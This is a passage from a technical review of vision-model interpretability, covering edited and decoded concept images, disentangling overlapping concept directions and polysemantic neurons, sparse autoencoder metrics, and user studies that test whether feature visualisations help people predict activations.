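| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top and edited | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and bottom | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top, bottom and edited | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Bottom images helped far more than edited ones. For NABirds with DINOv3, they raised accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 points for edited images. Bottom images also need no decoder, so they are the first thing to add to a grid of top images.

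Adding edited images to the top and bottom images raised accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations, which included another collection of birds and one of cars. Some of this gain may come from a difference in the prompts. The published prompt for all three kinds of image mentions a coloured overlay of the activations, but the prompt for top and bottom images does not.

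The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 0.6 points, so this drop could easily be chance. The drop from 74.7% to 71.4% when edited images were added to the top images alone is less likely to be chance. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, so photographs are often enough to choose the right image, but this would explain only a small gain, not a loss.

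The benchmark also excludes concepts with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it does not show whether edited images help with them. Top images are particularly misleading for these concepts.

A smaller test compared two ways of marking the active region in the top images, using 200 concepts from NABirds. The model was right 70.6% of the time with a coloured overlay and 67.0% with an outline. But in another test with 200 concepts from the same dataset and encoder, the model was right 63.4% of the time with top images, so small differences between tests of this size are unreliable. An overlay, unlike an outline, shows how strong the activation is at each patch. An outline is still worth adding if the concept might be a colour.

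That second test also compared images with one-sentence descriptions based on them. With top, bottom and edited images, the model was right 72.9% of the time when it saw the images and 67.1% when it read the description, so a short description evidently loses some of what the images contain.

### Edits that do not follow the concept

An edited image is useful only if it expresses the concept more strongly or weakly, as intended. Gu and colleagues checked this by encoding the edited images again. The concept's score moved in the intended direction for 64.4% of edits to patch concepts and 87.0% of edits to [CLS] concepts. About half would do so if the edits had no systematic effect, so control over patch concepts is weak.

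The scores also often failed to rise steadily with the strength of the edit. They did so in 63.1% of the series for patch concepts and 73.9% of those for [CLS] concepts. Anyone using the method should therefore print the new score under each edited image and discard any series in which the scores move the wrong way.

### Concepts without a clear opposite

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, decode edited [CLS] vectors directly. They use a diffusion model that generates an image from a whole-image vector. For a concept direction v, they change the vector z as follows:

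z* = z + v(a* − a) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the current score, and z* has exactly the target score a*. Decoding one vector with a high target and one with a low target gives a pair of images that should differ only in the concept.

A language model was given images with and without the concept and wrote a label for it. It then used the label to predict which of up to 200 other images showed the concept. The table gives the average F1 score in per cent. Guessing would score about 50.

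| Contrast images | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images without the concept | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Real images closest to the edited vector | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Decoded pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Decoded pairs gave the best labels for faces, but for the other two collections they gave worse labels than using no contrast images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of concept involved. Glasses and hats can be removed from a face while the rest stays the same, but it is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

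The decoder's accuracy does not seem to explain why its images helped with faces but not with satellite images, because it was more accurate for satellite images. After decoding and re-encoding, the vectors had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.84 for satellite images and 0.75 for faces.

In the third row, the real images closest to an edited vector led to worse labels than random images did, probably because very few real photographs differ only in the concept. These near misses can help test a proposed name, but they should not replace ordinary low-scoring images.

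### Adding a concept to a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues avoid the decoder by using models that already connect a vision encoder to a language model. They give the encoder a plain white image and add the concept's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to every position in a middle layer. They then ask the language model to describe the image. This method needs only the direction, with no probe set.

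The evaluation generates images from a description and computes the concept's score for each one. The ranking score is the probability that a generated image scores higher than a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for Gemma 3, using photographs in which a mask hides the inactive patches or an overlay marks the active ones. For the last row, the direction is added while the encoder processes the top images.

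| Evidence given to the language model | Ranking score, masks | Ranking score, overlays | Called animals, masks | Called animals, overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the concept added | 0.675 | 0.675 | – | – |
| Top images | 0.723 | 0.791 | 23 of 300 | 125 of 300 |
| Top images with the concept added | 0.788 | 0.838 | 12 of 300 | 116 of 300 |

Like the earlier figures for InternVL3, the last two columns count descriptions that changed from a background to an animal, and cover only the 300 directions on which the methods disagreed most. The counts use the blank-image descriptions as the reference, so they cannot measure how often those descriptions are wrong.

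Overlays gave higher ranking scores than masks but also many more of these apparent mistakes, possibly because a description can score well even if it includes extra content. If a direction responds to branches, the description "bird on a branch" is wrong about the bird, but images generated from it will still contain branches and score well. Masks are therefore safer for deciding whether a direction responds to an object or its background.

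The blank image works better as a check on a description than as its only source. It had the lowest ranking score of the three methods, but descriptions from top images were generally better when they resembled the one from the blank image. If the two descriptions differ, it is worth re-examining the top images with attention to their backgrounds.

A random direction provides a useful control. In a test with 1,000 directions, real ones had an average ranking score of 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random vectors of the same length, so the descriptions depend on the concept and not just on the disturbance. However, the largest version of Gemma 3 described a blank image *without* any added concept as a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly called it blank. The test should always include an unedited blank image to show what the model describes when no concept has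 been added.

### Content from the decoder and damage from strong edits

Like an image generator, a decoder can add content unrelated to the concept. Strengthening the stripes concept in an image of a horse might also give the horse a zebra's upright mane, even if the direction has nothing to do with manes. Applying an unrelated direction of the same size to the same patches is a useful comparison, because changes that appear in both images probably don't represent the concept.

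The decoder's input vectors may also lack some properties of the image. According to *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026), a decoder can recover recognisable objects without matching the lighting, colour relations or textures of the source image. Giving it the register vectors as well as the patch vectors reduced a standard measure of reconstruction error by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for DINOv3. RecSAEI's decoder uses only patch vectors, so its images are weaker evidence about concepts such as lighting. *DecQ* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that keeping the encoder fixed limits fine spatial detail. Changing the strength of a concept for a very fine texture might therefore produce no visible change.

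Strong edits cause a different problem, because they produce vectors unlike any the decoder has learned to handle. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gave two decoders the same shifted vectors, which came from a different combination of layers. The standard decoder had an image error of 27.73, while one trained to tolerate such shifts had an error of 1.92. These shifts did not come from concept edits, but the result shows that the decoder can cause a broken image. It is best to increase the strength in small steps and ignore everything after the picture starts to break down.

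The vision model may also process edited activations in an unusual way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes cases where an intervention produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses. A white image with the same vector added at every position is a particularly unnatural input, so the resulting description needs support from real photographs.

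The evaluations are themselves limited because they rely on other models instead of people. A language model makes the judgements in the studies by Gu and colleagues and Meissen and colleagues, while the ranking score of Ferrando and colleagues depends on what an image generator draws from each description. People might find different images helpful. A wrong label can also score well. Meissen and colleagues show that if a detector finds the true concept with an F1 score of φ, and a wrong label overlaps with that concept with an F1 score of c, the wrong label scores about c × φ. Suppose 90% of striped things are animals and 90% of animals are striped. The label "animal" would then score 0.9 for a perfect stripe detector, the same as the correct label "stripes" would score for a detector with an F1 score of 0.9.

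## Recognising and separating concepts that are mixed together

A viewer can't tell from a grid of orange striped animals whether the model mixes the two concepts or they only occur together in the photographs. One neuron may respond to unrelated properties, like the polysemantic neuron for cats and cars. Two directions may overlap, usually because their concepts often occur together in the data, so each also responds partly to the other's concept. Or the model may have separate directions for orange and stripes, and the concepts look mixed in the grid only because the same tigers activate both.

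| | Unrelated properties in one neuron | Overlapping directions | Separate concepts in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | Groups of images with nothing visible in common | Both properties at the top, and often the other property alone further down | Both properties at the top, but rarely the other property alone |
| Heat map | Marks a different object in each group | Spreads to the other property's region | Matches the other concept's map |
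| Generated image | A hybrid, or different objects from different starting points | Contains traces of the other property | Shows one property, unless a generator adds the other |
| Intervention | Can add either property | Changes both properties | Changes one property |
| Confirming check | Cluster the images by the lower-layer neurons that drive the score | Compute the cosine, and score images that show only the other property | Score pairs of images that differ in one property |

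The top of the grid looks the same in the second and third columns, so the lower-ranked images are more informative. If plain orange cats get moderate scores for stripes, the directions overlap, but if they score near zero, the directions are probably separate. When the probe set has no plain orange cats, edited images can replace them, including those produced by Gu and colleagues' RecSAEI method.

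### What an overlap does to the scores

Suppose the direction for neckties is (1, 0) and the one for moustaches is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. A patch that contains only a moustache, at strength 1, has activations (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.6 for neckties. It would rank above a patch that contains only a half-hidden necktie, at strength 0.5.

Subtracting the shared component from the necktie direction removes this error:

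(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The moustache patch now scores 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. But a patch with only a necktie scores 0.64 instead of 1. Rescaling the new direction to length 1 raises this score to 0.8 but amplifies any noise in the activations by the same factor. If the cosine were 0.9, the necktie patch would score only 0.44 after rescaling, so a faint necktie could be hard to distinguish from noise.

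The subtraction can also remove part of the concept itself. The directions for beards and moustaches may overlap because both are facial hair. Removing the moustache component from the beard direction could leave a direction for chins and cheeks, and its image grid would misrepresent the model's concept of a beard.

### Overlap that comes from the data

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a concept activation vector entangled with a second concept if every image showing the second concept scores higher on the vector than every image without it. They trained networks on three versions of an artificial dataset of coloured, textured shapes and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle". When all combinations were equally common, the vectors' cosine similarity was not positive. When only triangles were red, it was slightly positive. When red and triangle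 always occurred together, it was almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept.

The vectors for colours that exclude each other had negative cosines with one another. The vector for red therefore also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and the images it ranks lowest may be mostly blue and green shapes. A viewer who expects those images only to lack red could misread them.

Overlap can also give a false impression of how the model makes decisions. In the version where only triangles were red, Nicolson and colleagues found that a small step along the red vector often raised the score for the class "striped triangles", although colour has no part in the definition of the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so they think the network is unlikely to use red. This is reasonable, but a network could still treat red as extra evidence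 for a triangle without needing it.

A concept vector's accuracy also depends on which images are used as examples without the concept. In a network that detects melanoma, vectors for medical concepts separated their examples from random images with only 50–65% accuracy. Replacing the random images with ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. A vector with accuracy near 50% encodes almost nothing, so accuracy is worth checking before making a grid.

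A concept vector's overlap with another may come from the model or from the photographs used to train the vector. One can test this by retraining the vector on a balanced set, with equal numbers of images showing both concepts, only the first, only the second and neither. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors drops sharply, the original photographs caused most of the overlap.

### Training concept vectors to overlap less

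Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train many concept vectors together and penalise overlap:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how badly the vectors fit the labelled images. Each row of C is a concept's vector with length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine of every pair. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty. α sets the penalty's weight, and the user can also give extra weight to particular pairs.

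The experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The vectors became almost orthogonal. Their AUROC, the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, fell only slightly on average. It rose for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A very large α produced orthogonal vectors that no longer matched their concepts well.

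Edited images show the difference. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can turn an altered internal representation back into a picture. When they added the ordinary necktie vector to the representation of a face, the picture gained a moustache and glasses as well as a necktie. The decorrelated vector added the necktie and little else.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence than those few example faces. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn it as a shortcut. They also put a white box on 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. The heat map for the ordinary timestamp vector marked both the timestamp and the box, while the map for the decorrelated vector concentrated on the timestamp. Suppressing the ordinary vector in the network's activations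 made the network clearly less accurate on clean photographs. When the decorrelated vector was suppressed instead, the network did well on photographs with and without timestamps.

The method needs labels for every concept it separates, and enough dimensions to keep the concepts' directions at right angles. A layer with 512 channels can hold forty such directions, but a dictionary of 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions must have some overlap. The method also penalises every overlap, even between related concepts such as beards and moustaches. It is therefore best to apply the penalty to pairs whose overlap has already caused a visible problem, such as a necktie edit that also adds a moustache.

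### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

A polysemantic neuron has no second direction to subtract. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate its concepts by looking at which neurons in the layer below produce its score:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, multiply the activation of every neuron in the layer below by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. The result is a list of contributions.
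3. Cluster these lists with k-means.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual neuron" with its own image grid. A new image belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its list.

One example is a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. In a simplified version, it might have one input for fur with a weight of 0.5 and another for lines with a weight of 0.4. If a dog image activates these inputs at 8 and 0, their contributions (weight times activation) are 4 from fur and 0 from lines. If a maze image activates them at 1 and 10, the contributions are 0.5 and 4. The contributions clearly distinguish the dog from the maze, even though the total scores, 4 and 4.5, are nearly the same.

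CRAFT's recursion also uses an earlier layer to split a concept, but it factorises all the activations there, whether or not they affect the score. PURE gives less weight to content that doesn't matter to the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, in photographs that also showed aeroplanes or boats. Clustering by the layer's own activations was more sensitive to the aeroplanes and boats than clustering by PURE's contributions.

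Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. They cropped each image to the region relevant to the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops in each cluster were. PURE's clusters were more coherent than those based on activations, and almost as good as clusters made by using DINOv2 to compare the crops directly. In the ResNet50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons looked clearly polysemantic by this measure. One neuron responded to both lipstick and boars, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

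Two clusters were too few for some neurons, which appeared to have three concepts, while others needed no split. No people judged the results, and CLIP can be wrong about which images belong together, as a later case shows.

A virtual neuron is only a label for a group of images. It has no weights of its own, so nobody can directly generate an image for it or change its strength. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) solves this by dividing the original neuron's incoming weights among several subunits. If an input clearly belongs to one cluster, its weight goes to that cluster's subunit. The subunits share the remaining weights equally. For example, a neuron with the weights (2, 3, 1) might split into subunits with (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5). For the inputs (1, 0, 2), these score 3 and 1, which add up to the original neuron's 4.

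The sum is exact for every input, so the split does not change the model's output. DUNE also chooses the number of clusters from the data, and it works on DINOv2, where it separated one neuron into dogs, violins and oceans. An earlier method, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), also splits a channel into real channels, but Bağcı and colleagues point out that it needs labels and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. PURE and DUNE find only the concepts that appear among the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so a concept with slightly lower scores can stay hidden in one of the parts.

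### Sparse autoencoders and the monosemanticity score

SAEs replace all of a layer's neurons at once with new directions. Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), measure whether the new directions are less mixed with the MonoSemanticity score:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, over all pairs of different images n and m

Here aₙ is the activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of images n and m. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead. With that formula, a direction that is active on few images could never score close to 1, yet many of the paper's directions do.

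The score agrees fairly well with people's judgements. In a study with 71 people and 1,000 questions, participants saw the top 16 images for each of two neurons and chose the more focused set. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Small differences in score mean little, because agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, compared with 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

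In each of five places in CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE directions scored between 0.57 and 1.00, even though some of the SAEs had no more directions than the layer had neurons. In the last layer, about 90% of the directions in an SAE of that size scored higher than the original neurons.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show the same object, with a similarity of 1 to each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. An SAE direction that is equally active on those 100 and inactive on the rest scores 1. A neuron that is most active on the same 100 but has half its maximum activation on the rest could score about 0.0004, although the two image grids would be identical. Such half-maximum activations are typical after rescaling if the neuron's values are spread around zero. Colin and colleagues' experiments,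 which showed images to viewers, are better evidence that dictionary directions are easier to read than neurons.

Making the SAE sparser raised the scores but lost information. With one active direction per image, the SAE reproduced 31% of the variance in the activations, and with fifty it reproduced 75%. Larger dictionaries had higher top scores, but when the dictionary was more than four times the layer's size, scores fell across most of the ranking. A direction that responds only to a few almost identical photographs can easily get a perfect score.

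Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that concepts are unmixed. The SAE that Sharma trained on aircraft photographs reproduced 99.8% of the variance, but even some of the directions picked for their clarity mixed different parts of the aircraft.

### Testing SAE directions with edited pairs

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), tests SAEs against properties that people have labelled. It describes three ways an SAE can separate concepts badly. It may split one concept over several directions, so that "striped belly" becomes one direction for stripes and one for bellies. A general direction may miss cases that a more specialised one covers. And concepts that often occur together may merge into a single direction, which is the problem the SAE was meant to solve.

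Klotz and colleagues match each label with up to three directions, because a model may split one concept across several. They start with the direction whose activating images best fit the label, then add the one that best covers the label's remaining images, and stop when the match no longer improves.

A good match may still depend on something that appears alongside the property, so the second test uses pairs of images that differ in only one respect. For example, an image editor changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted while keeping its pose and background the same. In a second collection, it removed one kind of object from a scene. An automatic classifier checked the edits, and then people checked them. Such pairs are also the most direct way to separate two concepts that are active in the same place.

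The TAPAScore summarises how the matched directions respond to the edit. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, the directions for "spotted" are active on 20 images before the edit and 60 after, a change of +0.4. If those for "plain" go from 70 to 40, their change is −0.3. The TAPAScore is the first change minus the second, which is 0.7. It would be close to zero if the directions responded only to the unchanged background.

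Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. For both controls, the TAPAScore fell almost to zero and the match with the labels dropped clearly, but the average MonoSemanticity score hardly changed. That average is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. As the researchers acknowledge, the score was not designed to evaluate a whole SAE, so it may still be useful for ranking directions within one. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that common measures of SAE quality disagree with one another.

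Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less selectively to the edits. The clearest case was an SAE that keeps a fixed number of directions active, used on bird photographs. It matched the labels better as its dictionary grew, up to 2,048 directions, but its TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. One likely reason is that a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a direction that fits a label by accident. Even untrained SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew.

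Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. The largest they tested had 4,096 directions, so it's unclear how the much larger dictionaries in other studies would perform. The tests also give no credit to a direction for a property that nobody labelled. Still, every SAE matched the labels much less well than simple classifiers trained on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not put into individual directions.

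### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may not fit into a single direction. Suppose a layer uses two dimensions to represent curved lines, with each orientation at a different point on a circle. A direction that points towards one orientation scores 1 for that orientation, 0.5 for the one 60 degrees further round the circle, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 on the opposite side. Its top images would all show curves with the same orientation, so a viewer would see what looks like a clear, unmixed concept and miss the other orientations.

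*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls such a curved or multi-dimensional region a concept manifold. Ideally, an SAE would use two directions that together span the whole circle. It may instead cover the circle with many directions that each respond to one section. Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant directions share the concept. Each direction can have a coherent image grid, with no sign that the grids belong to the same concept.

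Directions for the same concept may not have high cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues found it more informative to look at which directions are often or almost never active together, after adjusting for how often each is active. This method correctly grouped the directions for colours, days and temperatures, while cosine similarity did not. But the comparison used only three directions per concept, and all of these results come from Llama 3.1, a language model.

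*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from vision models. It replaces the SAE's single directions with blocks of several directions, and only a few blocks are active for any input. The length of a block's list of scores, treated as a vector, measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which form the concept takes. For example, scores of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both give a strength of 5 but represent different forms of the concept.

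In InceptionV1, the neurons that detect curves of different orientations all read from one continuous curve manifold. In DINOv3, the blocks described activations more compactly than single directions, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues also found manifolds for shadows and lighting. One block for rabbit faces placed the nose and the eyes in different regions.

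In a test on artificial data that followed the structure the method assumes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each concept, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The test shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds in real models.

Manifolds are another reason not to decorrelate directions automatically. Two points 53 degrees apart on the circle have a cosine of 0.6, the same as that between the necktie and the moustache. Subtracting one point from the other would distort a single concept instead of separating two. A better picture would arrange the images by position on the circle, so the viewer can see the orientation change gradually.

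### Two looks of one concept, or two concepts

Separate clusters of high-scoring images may show the same concept. One ResNet50 neuron that Dreyer and colleagues examined responded to toy windmills and dogs. CLIP put them in separate clusters, as most viewers probably would, but PURE did not. The neuron appeared to respond to triangular shapes, which both the windmills and the dogs' ears contain, so the two clusters may be different-looking examples of one concept.

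PURE can also make the opposite mistake. For two other neurons, it grouped together very similar photographs of one class, lacewings for one neuron and buckeyes for the other, and put everything else in the second cluster. Different inputs also don't prove that a neuron represents two concepts. Olah and colleagues traced the inputs of a neuron that responds to dog heads and found separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Clustering by contributions could easily split this neuron in two, although "dog head" describes it well.

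The activations at one layer can't show whether a neuron represents one concept or two. They differ whenever two photographs differ in anything the layer represents, and the neuron's own score can be identical for a dog and a windmill. It helps to know how later layers use the score. If they treat both groups of photographs alike, the model is using the neuron for one concept, even if people have no word for it. If they rely on other neurons to tell the groups apart, as they must for cats and cars, two concepts are more likely.

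A more practical test is to find or make an image that has only the property the two groups seem to share. If a plain triangular sail activates the windmill neuron strongly, "triangle" is a good name. For the neuron that responded to turtles, divers, whales and sharks, the test images would be an empty underwater scene and a shark on a white background. Strong activation on the water alone would support "underwater", while strong activation on the shark alone would suggest that the neuron responds to the animals. If both activations are weak, the neuron may need an animal and water together, and more images from the same group will not show which combinations activate it.

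## Testing whether the pictures help a viewer predict the model

If a picture shows viewers what a concept responds to, they should be able to predict how strongly new images will activate it. In the usual test, viewers see the picture next to two new photographs and choose the one they think has the higher activation score. They don't have to name the concept, and researchers check their choices against the model's scores.

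Guessing gives an average score of 50%, but a viewer can score higher by luck on a short test. With 20 pairs, a guesser gets at least 14 right about 6% of the time, and at least 15 right about 2% of the time.

Accuracy above 50% can also come from general knowledge about photographs. A viewer might assume, for example, that the image with the clearer object always has the higher score. The test therefore needs a control group that judges the same pairs without the picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines explanation utility as the difference between the two groups:

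utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

Another problem is that a viewer can score well on easy pairs with the wrong concept in mind. Suppose a concept responds to branches, but a viewer thinks it responds to birds. In 90% of the pairs, one photograph shows a bird on a branch and the other shows neither. The remaining pairs contain no birds. The viewer gets the first group right, guesses on the rest and scores about 95%. A pair with an empty branch in one photograph and a flying bird in the other would expose the mistake. RecSAEI's benchmark reduces this problem by pairing similar photographs.

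### Photographs against generated images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to use this test for channels in the middle of a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it. These were either photographs or images generated with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The two test images were always photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range.

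Ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with generated images and close to 50% with neither. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Some trials repeated one of the displayed images as a test image, to check that participants were paying attention.

In a second experiment, 23 people were correct 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with generated images. Specialists did no better than people with no experience of neural networks. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for generated images. Adding more examples and adding weakly activating images both tended to help.

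The comparison favours photographs, because the test images are also photographs with extreme scores. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a model responds to natural images. That is a good reason to start with photographs, but generated images may reveal a pattern that viewers overlook in photographs, such as the diagonal strokes in the Stable Diffusion example. Participants in VITAL's user study were reported to be slightly more accurate than this with generated images, but they saw different neurons and pairs, so the result doesn't show that VITAL's images are better than photographs.

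### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

One argument for generated images is that they isolate what causes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different place. One square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose which copy activated the channel more.

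The study used 323 crowd workers, with 50 people for each of five displays. The table shows their accuracy.

| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed sets, or photographs blurred outside the most important region | 66–67% |
| No images | 60% |

The pictures added only about 7 percentage points, and generated images had no clear advantage. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time. Participants who saw no images may have used a similar rule.

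The test was hard partly because the two copies sometimes had similar activations, and accuracy tended to rise as the activations differed more. The squares also had a fixed size, so they could cover several properties at once. The study is good evidence against a special causal benefit from that generation method, but weaker evidence about later methods. Fel and colleagues used the same test for MACO on output neurons, and participants found a vision transformer harder to predict than two convolutional networks.

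### Larger models and harder pairs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger models are easier to interpret, as they might be if they have room to give each concept its own neuron. It compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, using the two-choice test with photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation.

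When viewers saw photographs, their accuracy was around 80% for every model. None was clearly easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. Generated images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the pairs harder for two of the models. They kept the displayed images the same but replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image activates the unit more than 99 in 100 photographs do. With generated images, it fell almost to chance. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes didn't necessarily remain easy.

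An accuracy of 80% or 90% on extreme pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of the range. For a concept with several forms, some of the drop may come from test images that show a form missing from the display. The researchers found a single smooth peak in the activations, which they took as a sign that the harder images still belonged with the displayed ones. However, two forms can have overlapping scores, so a single peak doesn't rule out a missing form.

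### Correct answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the test. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit responds to. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could answer by elimination, because if one test image resembled the weakly activating examples, the other was probably correct.

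The new baselines reverse the order of the two models. The 2023 study reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer is more than 26 points above its own.

Elimination is sometimes acceptable, because the lowest-scoring images for an ordinary dot product carry information about the direction. But a test of whether viewers have understood the concept needs a separate control for elimination.

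Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heat maps for an SAE direction. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the concept to appear. The click's score depends on p, the share of the new photograph's heat map that is no brighter than the clicked point, and on m, the same share for the map's average brightness:

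score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.6 and p is 0.9, the score is 0.875. A click on a point of average brightness always scores 0.5, whether the map has one small bright spot or a large bright area.

In the other task, participants described the concept in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language model measured how similar their descriptions were to one another. The table shows results from both tasks for six vision transformers, based on 377 participants. Pointing scores are out of 100.

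| Model | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, although DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score and the least agreement. Asking viewers how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. The models whose concepts covered smaller regions scored higher on both tasks.

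The correct answers for pointing come from a heat map, which only estimates what caused the score. Rescoring the clicks with a different attribution method left the models in roughly the same order.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on other tasks, but six models are too few to support this. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy on classification and segmentation were all negative, and even one of −0.77 was not statistically significant.

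### Replacing the viewers with an image-similarity model

Testing each of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with human viewers would require over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replace the viewer with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

The method computes the average similarity of each test image to the strongly activating examples, then subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is D₊ for the correct image and D₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

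p = σ(α(D₊ − D₋))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the simulated viewer is. For example, p is about 0.92 when D₊ = 0.3, D₋ = −0.1 and α = 6. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

The score correlated with human accuracy in the 2023 study at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for whole models. Random variation in the human answers limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to choose units that nobody had tested, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easier than the low-scoring ones. This is strong evidence that the score predicts how people do on this test.

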